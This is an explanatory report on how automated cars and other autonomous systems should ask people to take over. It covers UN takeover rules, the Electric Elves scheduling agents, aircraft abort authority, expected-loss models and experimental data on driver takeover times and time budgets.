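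This was a small, exploratory study of people working under rules they had just learned. It did not test whether any of the proposed interventions would have worked, and leaving the matter to the pilots may have been right. The claim that training can't help is therefore much stronger than the evidence. But the participants were experts and had as much time as they wanted. Someone who looks up from a book to find their car changing lanes has neither advantage, and a right to veto is of little use to a person who can't tell whether the machine is making a mistake.

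### Lane changes that the car starts

This dilemma already exists on the road. UN Regulation 171 covers Level 2 systems, so the driver is responsible throughout. According to S&P Global, the regulation allows a car to start a lane change by itself on the motorway if the system constantly monitors the driver.

A lane change usually leaves the operating mode as it was, but the division of authority is the same, since the car acts and a driver who thinks it is wrong has to stop it. In the overtaking experiment by Walch and colleagues, moving into the next lane took two or three seconds. A driver who only realises what the car is doing once it begins to move therefore has very little time to check for traffic behind and stop the manoeuvre.

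Driver monitoring makes it more likely that the driver is looking at the road, but it can't establish that the driver has understood the situation. Billings's objection to holding people responsible for something they lack full authority over also applies here, because the driver is held responsible for a manoeuvre that the car selected, started and mostly completed.

The car could also ask the driver first. BMW's Motorway Assistant, another supervised system that S&P Global describes, has drivers confirm an automated lane change with their gaze. This takes hardly any effort and provides at least some evidence of where the driver looked before the car moved. Asking seems better for an optional lane change, because the car stays in its lane if the driver doesn't confirm.

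### Never depending on a handover

Some engineers go further and argue that a safe system should never depend on a person taking over. Google's car project came to this view after a 2012 trial in which employees from outside the project used cars that could drive themselves on motorways. Google told them that the technology was at an early stage and that they had to watch the road the whole time, but cameras inside the cars showed that they didn't. The project's 2015 public report described someone who turned round at 65 mph to search the back seat for a laptop and charge a phone. John Krafcik, who later ran Waymo, the company that grew out of the project, said users had also fallen asleep.

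The project concluded that people trust the technology very quickly once they see it working, and then find it hard to switch in and out of driving. It gave up on the motorway assistant and concentrated on cars that would need no driver.

The trial is good evidence against asking people to supervise a car that rarely needs them. It is less informative about Level 3, whose drivers don't have to watch the road, and it did not measure how well people would have responded to a takeover request. A sleeping driver would be a serious problem in both kinds of car.

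Bryant Walker Smith, a law professor who works on the regulation of automated driving, makes a more general argument in a Reuters report by Eckert and Roy from February 2026. A Level 3 car has to detect that it will need help, warn the driver, and keep driving until the driver takes over. He estimates this wait at "minimum 6 seconds, probably much more". At 110 km/h, a car travels more than 180 metres in six seconds, so it has to detect its limits at least that far ahead and drive safely towards them. He thinks it makes more sense to build Level 4 cars that work in enough conditions to be useful.

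If a car can recognise its limits that far ahead, it might as well use the time to stop safely. But stopping safely is sometimes harder than continuing for a few seconds, for example on a stretch of motorway without a shoulder. Waymo's robotaxi service runs without passengers ever taking the wheel, but Albergotti (2025) notes in *GM takes self-driving competition to a new level* that the cars sometimes need remote help when their computers can't handle a situation. They can also stop where they block the street.

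### Why BMW and Mercedes-Benz withdrew from Level 3

In 2026 two carmakers that had sold Level 3 systems dropped them, at least for now. The reasons they gave were mostly commercial, so their decisions lend little support to the view that handovers are unsafe.

BMW Group (2023) introduced Personal Pilot L3 as an option that let drivers do other things at speeds up to 60 km/h. According to heise online's *Autonomous Driving*, it cost an extra €6,000, and BMW decided to leave it out of the revised 7 Series because of limited customer benefit and a lack of demand. BMWBlog reports that the system did not work in rain, in wintry weather, at toll plazas or in construction zones.

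Eckert and Roy report that Mercedes-Benz, the only company to have offered Level 3 in the United States, halted its programme because low speeds, restricted conditions and geographical limits had reduced demand. It plans to bring back an improved version in a few years. Stellantis had already shelved its Level 3 system in 2025, citing high costs, technical challenges and doubts about demand. A McKinsey survey they cite put the cost of developing a Level 3 motorway system at up to $1.5 billion, roughly twice that of a Level 2 system that also works on city streets. Krafcik's criticism in their report is also about value for money, as he says "the juice isn't worth the squeeze" for carmakers and customers.

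The handover is still part of these commercial reasons. S&P Global lists regular deactivation among the things that disappointed customers, and a car that keeps handing back control saves its driver little time. The law firm Greenberg Traurig says that both the manufacturer and the driver may face liability claims if a takeover request comes too late or the driver doesn't respond, and that some carmakers left Level 3 for this reason. TechInsights' *BMW's L3 Retreat* (2026) takes a similar view of BMW, saying the handover problem was "managed rather than solved". These are outside analysts' interpretations, however, and BMW itself cited demand and profit.

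What the companies did next also suggests that problems with handovers were not the main reason for the withdrawals. Both turned to more capable Level 2 systems. DeMattia's *Mercedes Is Bringing Hands-Free Driving To Certain U.S. Highways In 2027* describes one from Mercedes-Benz that drives from door to door in cities as long as the driver supervises it. Such a car depends on its driver more than a Level 3 car does, since the driver may have to step in without any request. A company worried mainly that people are bad at taking over would probably not choose such a system. A wish to save money and leave responsibility with the driver explains the choice much better.

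### The companies still pursuing eyes-off driving

Companies that still want to let drivers look away mostly answer the commercial objection. Ford plans to offer a Level 3 system on affordable electric cars from 2028, and its executive Doug Field told Reuters it would start saving drivers time immediately. Sam Abuelsamid, a market analyst quoted in AP's *From ‘hands-free’ to ‘eyes-off’*, expects people to be more willing to pay once they no longer have to watch the road. He says a group of companies is aiming for 2028 with systems that work at motorway speeds on more kinds of road. Such systems would remove the limits that made the BMW and Mercedes-Benz systems unattractive. Handovers would also happen at higher speeds, although perhaps less often.

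Ta Nea reported that, as of February 2026, Honda was working on Level 3 automation for its 0 series of electric cars, with mass production planned for after 2027. It also reported that China had approved its first Level 3 cars for public roads, from Changan and BAIC. Approval shows that a regulator is prepared to allow handovers, but not how well drivers manage them.

General Motors has changed its position on Level 3 autonomy. In 2024 a GM executive said the company was working hard to turn Super Cruise, its hands-free system, into "an L3 solution" (Dnistran, 2024, *GM Wants Super Cruise To Do Hands-Off, Eyes-Off Driving Assistance*). A year later GM announced eyes-off motorway driving for 2028, which journalists described as Level 3. But in October 2026 its chief product officer, Sterling Anderson, said "We are not developing L3 autonomy". According to Walford (2026), in *Autonomous Hands-Off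 Driving Coming to GM 1st to 2028 Cadillac Escalade IQ*, Anderson thinks the SAE levels look like a smooth progression but there is a gap between systems that need a person ready to take over and systems that don't. GM intends to move directly from the first kind to the second.

So GM now accepts the main objection to Level 3 while still promising drivers that they can look away. It may not be able to avoid all handovers. Walford notes that earlier reports described drivers taking over for motorway exits and complicated city streets. A car can announce an exit many minutes ahead, which is far easier on the driver than a sudden request before roadworks. A driver who has fallen asleep by the time the exit arrives is a harder case. To meet Anderson's standard, the car would have to continue to a later exit or find a safe place to stop without the driver's help.

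## The case for asking with a deadline and a fallback

Whether an autonomous system should ask a person depends on how much time there is, how likely the person is to answer correctly, and the consequences of waiting. Instead of always or never asking, a system that can estimate these could decide each time whether to ask, how long to wait, and what to do if no answer comes. Much of the theory comes from office software, where researchers could tolerate mistakes because a bad decision usually had minor consequences, such as a missed meeting.

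### When a question is worth the interruption

Horvitz, in *Principles of Mixed-Initiative User Interfaces*, a paper from 1999, set out the basic rule. His example was LookOut, a Microsoft program that read a user's email and offered to put appointments in the calendar. From the wording of a message, LookOut estimated the probability, p, that the user wanted to schedule something. It could then do nothing, ask the user, or go ahead and fill in an appointment. Each option has one value if the user wants the service and another if not, so its expected utility is the average of the two, weighted by their probabilities:

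expected utility = p × (value if the user wants the service) + (1 − p) × (value if the user doesn't)

The program should choose the option with the highest expected utility. Suppose that acting has a utility of 1 if the user wants the service and 0 if not, and that doing nothing has the reverse. Asking has a utility of 0.8 either way, because a question always takes some of the user's attention. If p is the probability that the user wants the service, the expected utility is p for acting, 1 − p for doing nothing, and 0.8 for asking. With these invented values, LookOut should do nothing if p is below 20%, ask if it is between 20% and 80%, and act if it is above 80%.

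If the user is concentrating on something else, a question might be worth only 0.6, and the range in which LookOut should ask shrinks to between 40% and 60%. If a question is worth less than 0.5, LookOut should never interrupt the user, however uncertain it is.

When a user ignored its question, LookOut waited for a time that depended on p and then withdrew. It waited longer if it detected the user saying "hmmm". It could also delay a question until the user had probably finished reading the message. These delays did little harm because doing nothing was a safe fallback: the user could always open the calendar by hand. A car approaching roadworks can't delay its question for long, because it will drive into the cones if it does nothing.

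### What a deadline does to the calculation

For a car, the calculation has to include the chance that nobody answers in time. It is easier to follow with losses than with utilities:

expected loss from asking = cost of interrupting + P(answer) × P(answer is wrong) × cost of a wrong choice + P(no answer) × cost of the fallback

Suppose that a wrong choice of mode causes a loss of 100, the fallback a loss of 20, an interruption a loss of 1, and a correct choice no loss. If the machine chooses wrongly 15% of the time, acting alone has an expected loss of 15.

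With ten seconds available, 95% of people answer and 5% of their answers are wrong. With four seconds, only 60% answer and 20% of their answers are wrong. The expected losses from asking are then:

- Ten seconds: 1 + 0.95 × 0.05 × 100 + 0.05 × 20 = 6.75
- Four seconds: 1 + 0.60 × 0.20 × 100 + 0.40 × 20 = 21

The machine should ask when it has ten seconds and act alone when it has four. With four seconds, asking is even worse than going straight to the fallback, which has a loss of 20, so a less reliable machine shouldn't ask either. One that chose wrongly 30% of the time should use the fallback immediately.

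Wrong answers do more damage here than missing ones. When 20% of answers are wrong, the average loss from an answer is 20, the same as from the fallback, so the total loss stays at 21 no matter how many people answer. When only 5% are wrong, asking beats acting alone as long as more than 40% of people answer. A prompt that hurries people into answering could therefore make the outcome worse.

Whether to ask also depends on the loss from the fallback. If the car could pull onto a wide, empty shoulder at a loss of 5, it should do so without asking, even with ten seconds to spare, because asking would result in a loss of 6. Engineers who want cars never to depend on a handover hold roughly this position. It holds where the loss from stopping is low, but on a motorway that loss varies from one kilometre to the next.

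### Planning for no reply

The example treats asking as a single choice made at the start. *Towards Adjustable Autonomy for the Real World* (Scerri, Pynadath and Tambe, 2011; first published in 2002) describes how a single choice failed in Electric Elves, a set of software agents at the University of Southern California. Each member of the research group had an agent called Friday, which could reschedule meetings, order lunch and volunteer its user to give a talk. Its hardest task was judging whether the user would get to a meeting on time, which it had to guess, partly from location data. The user usually knew, but everybody else might be sitting in the meeting room while Friday waited for a reply.

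The first version of Friday learned from users' past choices when to ask and when to decide for itself. Once it asked, it waited indefinitely for an answer, which left people waiting in the meeting room. The researchers then had it decide for itself if the user didn't answer within five minutes. After one timeout, it wrongly cancelled the group's weekly research meeting. After another, it volunteered Tambe for a talk he didn't want to give. One agent postponed a meeting almost 50 times, five minutes at a time. Another cancelled a meeting with the division director because it had overgeneralised from its training examples.

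A five-minute limit was reasonable only for some users. People at their desks took five minutes on average to reply, but people whom Friday reached on a handheld device took an hour. If reply times follow the exponential distribution that the paper assumes, about 63% of people at their desks would answer within the limit, compared with about 8% of those using a handheld. The agent would therefore usually end up deciding for anyone out of the office.

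Scerri and his co-authors concluded that the agent should plan a whole sequence of steps in advance, which they call a transfer-of-control strategy. It might ask the user, postpone the meeting to buy time, ask again, and finally decide by itself. They compare strategies by their expected utility:

EU(s) = ∫₀^∞ P(t) × [EQ(t) − W(t)] dt

- s is the strategy, and EU(s) is its expected utility.
- t is the time since the agent began the strategy.
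- P(t) is the probability density of a decision at time t, which depends on who has control at that moment.
- EQ(t) is the expected quality of that decision. It is the value of each possible outcome multiplied by its probability, so it is low for somebody who often makes costly mistakes.
- W(t) is the cost of having had no decision until time t, such as the wasted time of the people in the meeting room.

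The integral adds up the value of a decision at every possible moment, weighted by how likely the decision is to come then. If the agent asks the user, waits until time T and then decides by itself, the formula splits into two parts:

EU = ∫₀^T P(t) × [EQ_user(t) − W(t)] dt + P(no answer by T) × [EQ_agent(T) − W(T)]

Buying time changes the waiting cost. If the agent postpones the meeting at time Δ, it pays a fixed price, D_cost, and moves itself further from the deadline by an amount D_value. For a decision at a later time t, the total cost of waiting and postponing is then

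W(Δ) + [W(t − D_value) − W(Δ − D_value)] + D_cost

The cost already incurred by time Δ remains, but from then on it grows only as fast as it would have grown earlier. (The running text of the paper has two of these signs reversed, while its table of equations has them this way round.)

Under the same model, the agent should take the decision back once the expected loss from waiting longer exceeds the advantage of the user's judgement over its own. If that loss doesn't build up faster over time and the user remains equally likely to reply at any moment, an agent that was right to ask should wait indefinitely. But a car approaching roadworks should stop waiting at some point, because the loss from waiting rises steeply as the cones get closer.

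Scerri and colleagues calculated the expected utility of four strategies for different meetings. Three of the cases were as follows:

| Case | Agent decides at once | Ask and wait indefinitely | Ask, then decide | Ask, postpone, then decide |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Small meeting, user in the office | 14.8 | −277 | 41.9 | 42.05 |
| Small meeting, user away from the department | 14.8 | −60 million | 31.4 | 28.0 |
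| Large meeting, user away from the department | 14.6 | −2 × 10¹⁷ | 14.6 | 7.7 |

The enormous losses come from the assumption that the penalty for waiting grows exponentially, so they are a poor measure of how bad a delayed meeting is. The other columns are more informative. When the user is in the office, asking with a deadline is far better than deciding at once, but it is no better when the meeting is large and the user is away.

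The researchers replaced the learned rules with a Markov decision process, a planning method that uses the probabilities of what may follow to choose the best action in each situation. Ten people used the system heavily between June and December 2000, and it monitored nearly 700 meetings. For most users, about half of the meetings were delayed or cancelled, and the agents usually made at least half of those changes by themselves. None of the earlier catastrophic mistakes recurred. The new version couldn't postpone a meeting a fourth time, and users could forbid certain actions, such as moving a meeting to lunchtime.

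This is encouraging, but the researchers tested the system on themselves and didn't run the two versions side by side. The agents also led some users to start arriving a minute or two early, in case their agent decided they were late and delayed the meeting.

Sometimes a simple rule is enough. When the task was choosing who would present at research meetings, the stakes and response patterns hardly varied, so the researchers could replace the planner with three lines of code that asked and then decided. The two gave nearly the same results in tests on logs of earlier decisions. In 70% of randomly generated problems, however, the best strategy transferred control more than once. A carmaker could probably use a simple rule for motorway exits but might need several for roadworks, depending on the traffic and what the driver is doing.

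A car can give its driver more time to answer by slowing down. In the 2016 simulator experiment by Walch and colleagues, this roughly doubled the time before the car reached the obstacle. In Scerri and colleagues' model, gaining time is most valuable when the chance of a quick answer is moderate. A few extra seconds don't help if the driver is asleep or already about to answer. Slowing down on a motorway also has a drawback, because the traffic behind has to react.

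### Who should decide to abort a take-off

When an aircraft's engine fails during take-off, the pilot has to decide immediately whether to stop on the remaining runway or continue into the air and make an emergency landing. The standard rule is to stop if the aircraft is below a speed called V1 and to continue if it is at or above it. The crew works out V1 beforehand from the aircraft's weight, the runway and the conditions.

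The rule is simple, but the pilot has only a second or two to notice the alert, understand the situation, decide, and pull back the throttles (Inagaki, 2003, *Adaptive Automation*). A burst tyre or a bird strike can also feel like an engine failure.

Inagaki built a probability model of this decision. In the model, a sensor may give a false alert, and the pilot may misread the situation or hesitate, unsure whether the alert is genuine. Wrong decisions and late ones both cause losses that vary with the circumstances. He compared the expected loss after an alert when the pilot has authority with the expected loss when the computer has it.

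Whether the pilot or the computer should decide to abort a takeoff when an engine seems to have failed depends on the aircraft's speed. Far below V1, the highest speed at which the pilot can safely begin to abort, the pilot should have authority. Just below V1, the computer should have it if the pilot might hesitate over whether the engine has really failed. Between these speeds, it depends on the situation. Inagaki therefore concludes that designers should neither fully automate the decision nor always leave it to the pilot.

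This makes sense because hesitation quickly becomes more dangerous as the aircraft speeds up. At low speed, a pilot who takes another second to think still has enough runway to stop. Close to V1, the same second may take the aircraft past the point where it can stop safely, so a prompt decision by a fallible computer may be better than a good decision that comes too late. However, Inagaki's proof applies to his model, and a computer that often mistook a burst tyre for an engine failure should have less authority.

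In experiments that Inagaki ran with Takae and Moray, better displays alone did not make decisions as accurate as shifting authority between the person and the computer did. An "Engine failure" message means that the pilot should abort the takeoff before V1 but continue it afterward, so the pilot has to interpret the message when there is little time to decide. According to Inagaki's model, a pilot who is to keep authority throughout needs a display that gives the instruction directly, as "Go" or "Abort".

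Inagaki also describes a computer simulation of a nuclear plant emergency in which a steam generator tube has ruptured and somebody has to shut off the coolant flow in a pipe. The simulation compared three steps of the Sheridan and Verplank scale: asking for consent, allowing a limited time for a veto, and acting before informing the operator. The limited veto got the work done fastest on average, while acting first put the least mental load on the operator. No real operators took part, so the results depend on how the simulation modeled operators, but they suggest that a deadline can save time without excluding people.

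Moving authority back and forth can leave people unsure who is in charge, a problem that a fixed rule avoids. In 1994 the pilot of an Airbus approaching Nagoya, Japan, accidentally set the autopilot to abandon the landing and climb. The pilot still wanted to land and pushed the controls down, but hadn't followed the procedure for cancelling the climb. The autopilot treated the pilot's force as a disturbance and pushed harder the other way, and the aircraft crashed.

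The pilot knew which mode the autopilot was in, so displaying the mode wouldn't have been enough. Inagaki warns that people may also misjudge the condition that makes automation take over, especially if that condition is complicated. A fixed speed or a visible countdown is therefore likely to work better as the trigger than a hidden calculation, even if the calculation is slightly more accurate.

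### The UN rules for asking a driver to take over

Carmakers already have to follow a version of this approach under the United Nations' *UN Regulation No. 157* (2023), which covers automated lane keeping systems. These systems steer and control speed for long periods on roads that exclude pedestrians and cyclists and physically separate opposing traffic. The regulation came into force in January 2021, and the United Nations Treaty Collection's *United Nations Regulation No. 157* lists 57 parties to it. It originally allowed speeds of up to 60 km/h. Amendments in force since January 2023 raised the limit to 130 km/h and added provisions for changing lanes, according to GlobalAutoRegs' *UN R157*.

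The car must issue a transition demand, or takeover request, when it can't continue alone. But its duties depend on how much warning the situation gives:

| Situation | Examples | What the car does |
|---|---|---|
| Planned event | Leaving the motorway | Asks early enough to stop before the event if the driver doesn't respond |
| Unplanned event | Roadworks, bad weather, missing lane markings, a load falling from a lorry | Asks as soon as it detects the event |
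| Severe failure | Loss of power, failed brakes | May begin a minimal risk manoeuvre at once |
| Imminent collision | An obstacle that gentle braking can't avoid | Performs an emergency manoeuvre without waiting for the driver |

Gentle braking here means slowing by less than 5 metres per second each second. So the regulation has the car ask the driver first but lets it act without asking when there isn't time, much as Inagaki proposed for aircraft.

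After a transition demand, the car keeps driving and may slow down. It must switch off any film or other activity on its built-in displays, and within four seconds it must make the demand more insistent. If the driver doesn't take over, the car performs a minimal risk manoeuvre, slowing to a stop. Except after a severe failure, it must wait at least ten seconds from the start of the demand before beginning the manoeuvre. Under the amended rules, it may change lanes to reach a better place to stop, such as the hard shoulder. The driver can take control at any point.

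A car that holds the new maximum speed of 130 km/h travels about 360 metres during a ten-second wait. If it then brakes at 4 metres per second squared, it needs about 160 more metres to stop, so it has to handle more than half a kilometre of road after asking for help. At the original limit of 60 km/h, the same sequence takes about 200 metres. Slowing down during the wait shortens these distances, which is another reason to begin slowing early.

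The fixed minimum wait resembles the five-minute limit that failed in Electric Elves, since an alert driver and a sleeping one both get at least ten seconds. But when the time limit expired, Friday made a decision it was bad at making, whereas the car tries to stop, which needs much less judgement than finding a way round roadworks. Stopping can still be dangerous, but a fixed limit is easier to defend when the fallback doesn't depend on a guess about what the person wants.

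Under the regulation, however, the car can ask the driver only to take over driving. A driver who isn't ready to steer can't help by answering a transition demand, even if they could easily tell the car to wait behind an obstacle. If the car detected the problem early enough, it could apply Walch and colleagues' idea and ask for a decision before issuing the demand.

Cars that don't rely on a driver need different rules. *New global rules clear the road for driverless vehicles* (UN News, 2026) reports that a UN forum adopted the first global regulations for fully autonomous driving systems in June 2026. They include common safety requirements and a shared method for validating the vehicles. GlobalAutoRegs lists the new regulation as number 185 and records changes to its fallback requirements shortly before adoption.

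### Recognising a limit early enough to ask

Asking with a deadline works only if the machine recognises early enough that it needs help. This is easy for a motorway exit, which is on the map, but the car can't ask for help with roadworks until it detects them. The regulation can set how long the car must wait after asking, but a car that detects roadworks four seconds away can't give its driver ten seconds to respond.

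In the loss example, suppose the machine recognises its limit ten seconds ahead in 90% of cases and misses it completely in the rest, and that a miss carries a loss of 100, the same as a wrong choice. The expected loss of a machine that asks then rises from 6.75 to 0.9 × 6.75 + 0.1 × 100, or about 16. Ten of those points come from cases in which the machine never asked. Acting alone has an expected loss of 23.5, so asking still reduces the loss by about 7.4. Raising the detection rate from 90% to 99% would reduce it by about 8.4 more, which is slightly larger than the benefit of asking at the 90% rate.

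Ríos Insua, Caballero and Naveiro (2021), in *Managing driving modes in automated driving systems*, propose that the car should forecast its limits instead of waiting to reach them. It would track the conditions that define its operational design domain, down to temporary structures and tyre pressure, and repeatedly calculate

Pr(G_{t+k} ∉ G | D_t)

Here G_{t+k} stands for the conditions k time steps from now, G is the set of conditions the car can handle, and D_t is all the data it has collected. The expression is the probability that the car will soon be outside its domain. The car issues a standard warning if this probability passes one threshold and a critical warning if it passes a higher one.

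The car would also forecast the driver's state from signs such as head position and blinking, so that it doesn't treat a drowsy driver like an alert one. It would then compare the expected utility of its available modes, taking into account safety, comfort and travel time. After a handover, it would compare the driver's performance with its prediction, and could use the difference in later decisions. In effect, the car would estimate the answer rates and error rates that were assumed in the loss example.

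Forecasting is most useful for conditions that change gradually. One simple model from Ríos Insua and colleagues treats each condition as its previous value plus random variation. This may be adequate for thickening fog, but roadworks behind a bend appear suddenly, and a forecast based only on past sensor readings would give little warning of them. Recent enough map updates or reports from other vehicles could help. Ríos Insua and colleagues say that the forecast should cover at least the driver's reaction time and a safety buffer, but their example looks ahead only five seconds, in ten half-second steps, which is half the minimum wait in Regulation 157.

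Ríos Insua and his co-authors also suggest that the car issue a warning when its sensors detect something that was forecast to be very unlikely. This could catch problems that nobody had listed in advance, but only after the unexpected event has happened. Lower thresholds would bring earlier warnings but also more false ones. They tested their methods in a simulated case study, so we can't tell from the results how often a real car would miss a limit.

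A warning may also leave enough time for a perfect response but not for an ordinary one. In the 1995 crash near Cali, the crew reacted immediately when the ground-proximity alarm sounded, but they had extended the speed brakes for the descent and did not retract them. Inagaki thinks the aircraft could have escaped if it had retracted the brakes automatically when the pilots applied full thrust. Automatic retraction would have made sense because nobody would want full thrust and speed brakes at once. A machine that asks late could similarly handle the obvious parts of the response itself, such as slowing a car while the driver looks up.

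The hardest case is when a machine misses something without detecting a problem. Inagaki gives the example of a car cutting in front of a driver who is using cruise control that keeps a set distance from the car ahead. The driver assumes that the system has detected the new car and will brake. If the system is still following the first car, nothing triggers a warning, and the driver may brake too late. Inagaki recommends a display that shows which car the system is following, so that the driver can spot the mistake. That could work at Level 2, but a Level 3 driver may be reading, so the car has to detect the mistake itself.

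## How much time people need to respond

To take control of the car safely, a driver who has been reading must notice the takeover request, look up, put the book down, understand the traffic, decide what to do, start doing it, and steady the car. Researchers usually time only part of this sequence, so a short takeover time doesn't by itself mean that the handover went well.

Suppose a car travelling at 100 km/h issues its request ten seconds before it reaches the roadworks and doesn't slow down. One possible response, with invented times, looks like this:

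| Seconds after the request | Metres travelled | What happens |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | The request sounds |
| 0.5 | 14 | The driver notices it |
| 1 | 28 | The driver looks up |
| 2 | 56 | The driver has put the book down and is holding the wheel |
| 3.5 | 97 | The driver understands that the lane is closed |
| 4.5 | 125 | The driver decides to change lanes |
| 5 | 139 | The driver starts to steer |
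| 8.5 | 236 | The car is steady in the next lane |
| 10 | 278 | The car would have reached the cones |

The time budget is ten seconds and the takeover time is five, which leaves a takeover buffer of five seconds. Changing lanes takes 3.5 seconds, so the driver finishes with 1.5 seconds, or about 42 metres, to spare. If the driver needed two more seconds to understand the scene, the car would reach the cones before it had finished changing lanes.

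In practice the steps overlap. A driver can grab the wheel while still looking up, and can steer before understanding why. Researchers disagree about which step ends the takeover. Some measure until the driver's hands reach the wheel or press a button, and others until the first deliberate steering or braking. The driver in the table would have a takeover time of two seconds by the first method and five by the second.

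### Why the average is a poor guide

*Towards Safe and Comfortable Vehicle Control Transitions* (Liang, Calvert and van Lint, 2026) reviews research on how long people take to respond. It covers 100 papers published in English between 2010 and 2025, including six earlier reviews. Response time here means the time to the first deliberate input, which experimenters usually define as a steering angle of more than 2 degrees or a brake pedal pressed more than 10% of the way.

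In a 2019 analysis of 129 studies by Zhang and colleagues, the average time drivers took to take over from an automated car ranged from 0.69 to 19.79 seconds, with a mean of 2.72 seconds. Records from four vehicle manufacturers, covering 1,143 takeovers in real cars, gave averages between 0.83 and 3.10 seconds. Drivers in those cars were probably watching the road, so their times are a poor guide to how quickly someone reading a book would respond.

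Liang and colleagues count 23 causes of variation in how long drivers need to take over. Some make the takeover more demanding, such as the road, the weather, the traffic and the automation's behavior. Others affect what the driver can manage, including age, experience, tiredness, trust in the system and what the driver was doing beforehand. The causes are hard to separate because they influence each other and each experiment combines them differently.

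Traffic is one of the clearer influences on response time. In an experiment listed in the review, young drivers with no other task took an average of 2.58 seconds to respond on a fairly empty road and 3.52 seconds in dense traffic. A phone conversation added between 0.1 and 0.4 seconds. Reading or typing might cause a longer delay, because someone talking on the phone can still look at the road.

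The times also have a long tail, because they can't fall below zero but can be very long. In another experiment from the review, younger drivers who had been reading took 3.61 seconds on average, with a standard deviation of 1.79 seconds. If their times followed a lognormal distribution, which has this kind of tail, about 5% of them would need more than seven seconds to make their first input. About a third would need more than four seconds, leaving them less than three seconds of a seven-second budget to avoid a hazard. A designer who looked only at the average would expect every driver to have 3.4 seconds left. These drivers weren't in an urgent situation, though, and some would probably have responded faster if they had had less time.

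Eriksson and Stanton, at the University of Southampton, had already warned against designing for averages. The Human Factors and Ergonomics Society's *Over to You, Automation* (2017) describes their simulator study of 26 people aged 20 to 52. The participants drove on an ordinary motorway at 70 mph with nothing to avoid, whereas many earlier experiments had timed takeovers in critical situations. The car asked them to take over after 30 to 45 seconds, and they took between 1.9 and 25.7 seconds to do so. At 70 mph, the fastest driver would have travelled about 60 metres before taking over and the slowest about 800.

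A driver in no danger can sensibly finish a task before taking over, so a takeover time of 25.7 seconds doesn't show that anybody needed that long. Eriksson and Stanton feared that carmakers would apply takeover times from emergencies to routine handovers. A driver who gets seven seconds' notice of something harmless may brake or swerve as if avoiding a crash, which endangers everyone nearby.

The British Department for Transport's *Regaining Situational Awareness as a User in Charge* (2025) reports on 97 people in two driving simulators. They watched films, played Tetris, read magazines, did puzzles, drank water or pretended to eat popcorn while the car drove. In one scenario, which involved roadworks, the car was travelling at 68 mph when a sign appeared and the car asked them to take over "as soon as you feel ready and safe to do so".

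Some people took more than ten seconds to respond, which is the minimum wait under UN Regulation 157. Nobody had told them about that figure, and they had 30 seconds available, so some of the slower ones may have been taking care. Small tasks, such as putting the lid back on a pen, also delayed people. Responses to roadworks were slower and more variable than responses to clearing congestion, but the difference was less than half a second. Variation between people seems a more serious problem for a fixed limit than variation between these situations. Britain has not yet set a fixed limit in law, although the British Safety Council's *A visit to the Transport Safety Research Centre* describes a ten-second lead time as a core proposal.

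### How long the budget should be

Experiments commonly give drivers seven seconds to take over, and researchers recommend budgets of 5 to 15 seconds. In their review, Liang and colleagues subtracted the typical takeover time in each study from its recommended budget to find the buffer left over. On average, drivers took over after 2.65 seconds and had a buffer of 6.00 seconds. Liang and colleagues therefore suggest that the best buffer may be two or three times as long as the takeover itself.

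The six-second average is weaker evidence than it looks because it partly reflects which time budgets researchers chose to test. In eight of the eleven studies the review lists, the researchers recommended the longest budget they had tried or a longer one. Researchers who compare only four seconds with seven can't find out whether ten would be better.

Drivers also tend to use extra time when they have it. In a 2024 experiment from the same list, they took over after an average of 2.07 seconds with a three-second budget, 2.98 seconds with seven and 3.47 seconds with eleven, though the average was only 3.08 seconds with fifteen. Takeover time therefore varies with the time budget, so a designer can't measure it once for a driver and then add a margin.

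Liang and colleagues think a time budget can be too long as well as too short, because a driver who looks up and sees a clear road may take the request for a false alarm and go back to reading. They sketch an upside-down U, without numbers so far, in which handovers improve as the budget grows past the takeover time, level off, and then slowly get worse. The improvement is well supported, but the decline is more doubtful, since older people in one of their sources preferred 45 seconds to 15.

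A long time budget probably does less harm when the driver can see the reason for the request. If the car asks 30 seconds before roadworks hidden behind a bend, the driver may think the request is a mistake. A request 30 seconds before a signposted exit makes sense to the driver, and the car can repeat it in stages, as in *When there is no rush to take over* (2026).

### The Delft experiment on buffers

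Liang, Calvert and van Lint (2025) examined the buffer directly in *Adaptive Time Budgets for Safe and Comfortable Vehicle Control Transition*. Their 57 participants, aged 18 to 72, sat in a driving simulator at Delft University of Technology while the car drove itself at 100 km/h on a two-lane motorway. The experimenters kept them occupied with a memory task. Participants watched a blue box change position and pressed a button when its position matched the one a set number of steps earlier, up to two.

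Between 30 and 60 seconds into each drive, three beeps sounded and the words "Please Take Over!" appeared on the windscreen. A collision blocked the lane seven seconds, or about 194 metres, ahead. The driver had to take over, move into the left lane, pass the collision, move back and return control to the car. Each driver did this nine times, with three levels of traffic and three levels of the memory task. After each drive, participants rated their performance and their fear of an accident, and said how many more or fewer seconds they would have liked.

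No drivers crashed, but in denser traffic they braked harder, steered more sharply and came closer to a collision, and they felt less safe and less satisfied. The memory task had weaker effects. Harder versions of it brought drivers closer to a collision and worried them more, but did not significantly change how hard they braked or steered, or whether they felt they had enough time.

Drivers with a buffer of about five to six seconds were the most satisfied, felt almost no risk and braked most gently. Buffers of four, five and six seconds did not differ significantly on two of the safety measures, the sharpest steering and the closest approach to a collision. The main reasons to prefer five or six seconds over four are therefore comfort and gentler braking.

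A bigger problem is that the experimenters did not assign these buffers. Every driver had seven seconds, so a buffer of five to six seconds means the driver took over within one or two. Such drivers may have done well because they had more time left, or because they were more skilled, more alert or in lighter traffic. The results can't show that a slow driver would do equally well if the car asked earlier. An earlier experiment by Li and colleagues came closer to testing this, because it offered people buffers of three, four, five and six seconds. All the takeovers succeeded, and people liked four seconds best.

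Liang and colleagues also divide the buffer into a safety buffer, the time a driver spends avoiding the hazard, and a comfort buffer, the time that remains. In the roadworks table, these are 3.5 and 1.5 seconds. Drivers who took less than a second to avoid the hazard seemed rushed, and the experimenters recommend allowing more time than that. Drivers with a longer comfort buffer braked more gently but did not differ significantly on the other five measures, including satisfaction.

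What drivers said they wanted is more useful for setting a budget. Most of them wanted more than seven seconds, and those who had been slower to take over wanted more than the others. A straight line fitted to the typical answers gives

preferred time budget = 0.86 × takeover time + 6.14 seconds

A driver who takes over after two seconds would therefore prefer a time budget of about 7.9 seconds, and one who takes five seconds would prefer about 10.4. These budgets leave buffers of about 5.9 and 5.4 seconds after taking over. So slower drivers want an earlier request but roughly the same buffer, at least when everyone has to make the same lane change.

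### Predicting a driver's takeover time

From these preferences Liang and colleagues derived a rule for an adaptive time budget, meaning one that the car sets separately for each takeover. The car predicts how long the driver will take and adds a buffer:

- If the predicted takeover time is three seconds or less, time budget = predicted takeover time + 6.35 seconds.
- If it is longer, time budget = predicted takeover time + 5.30 seconds.

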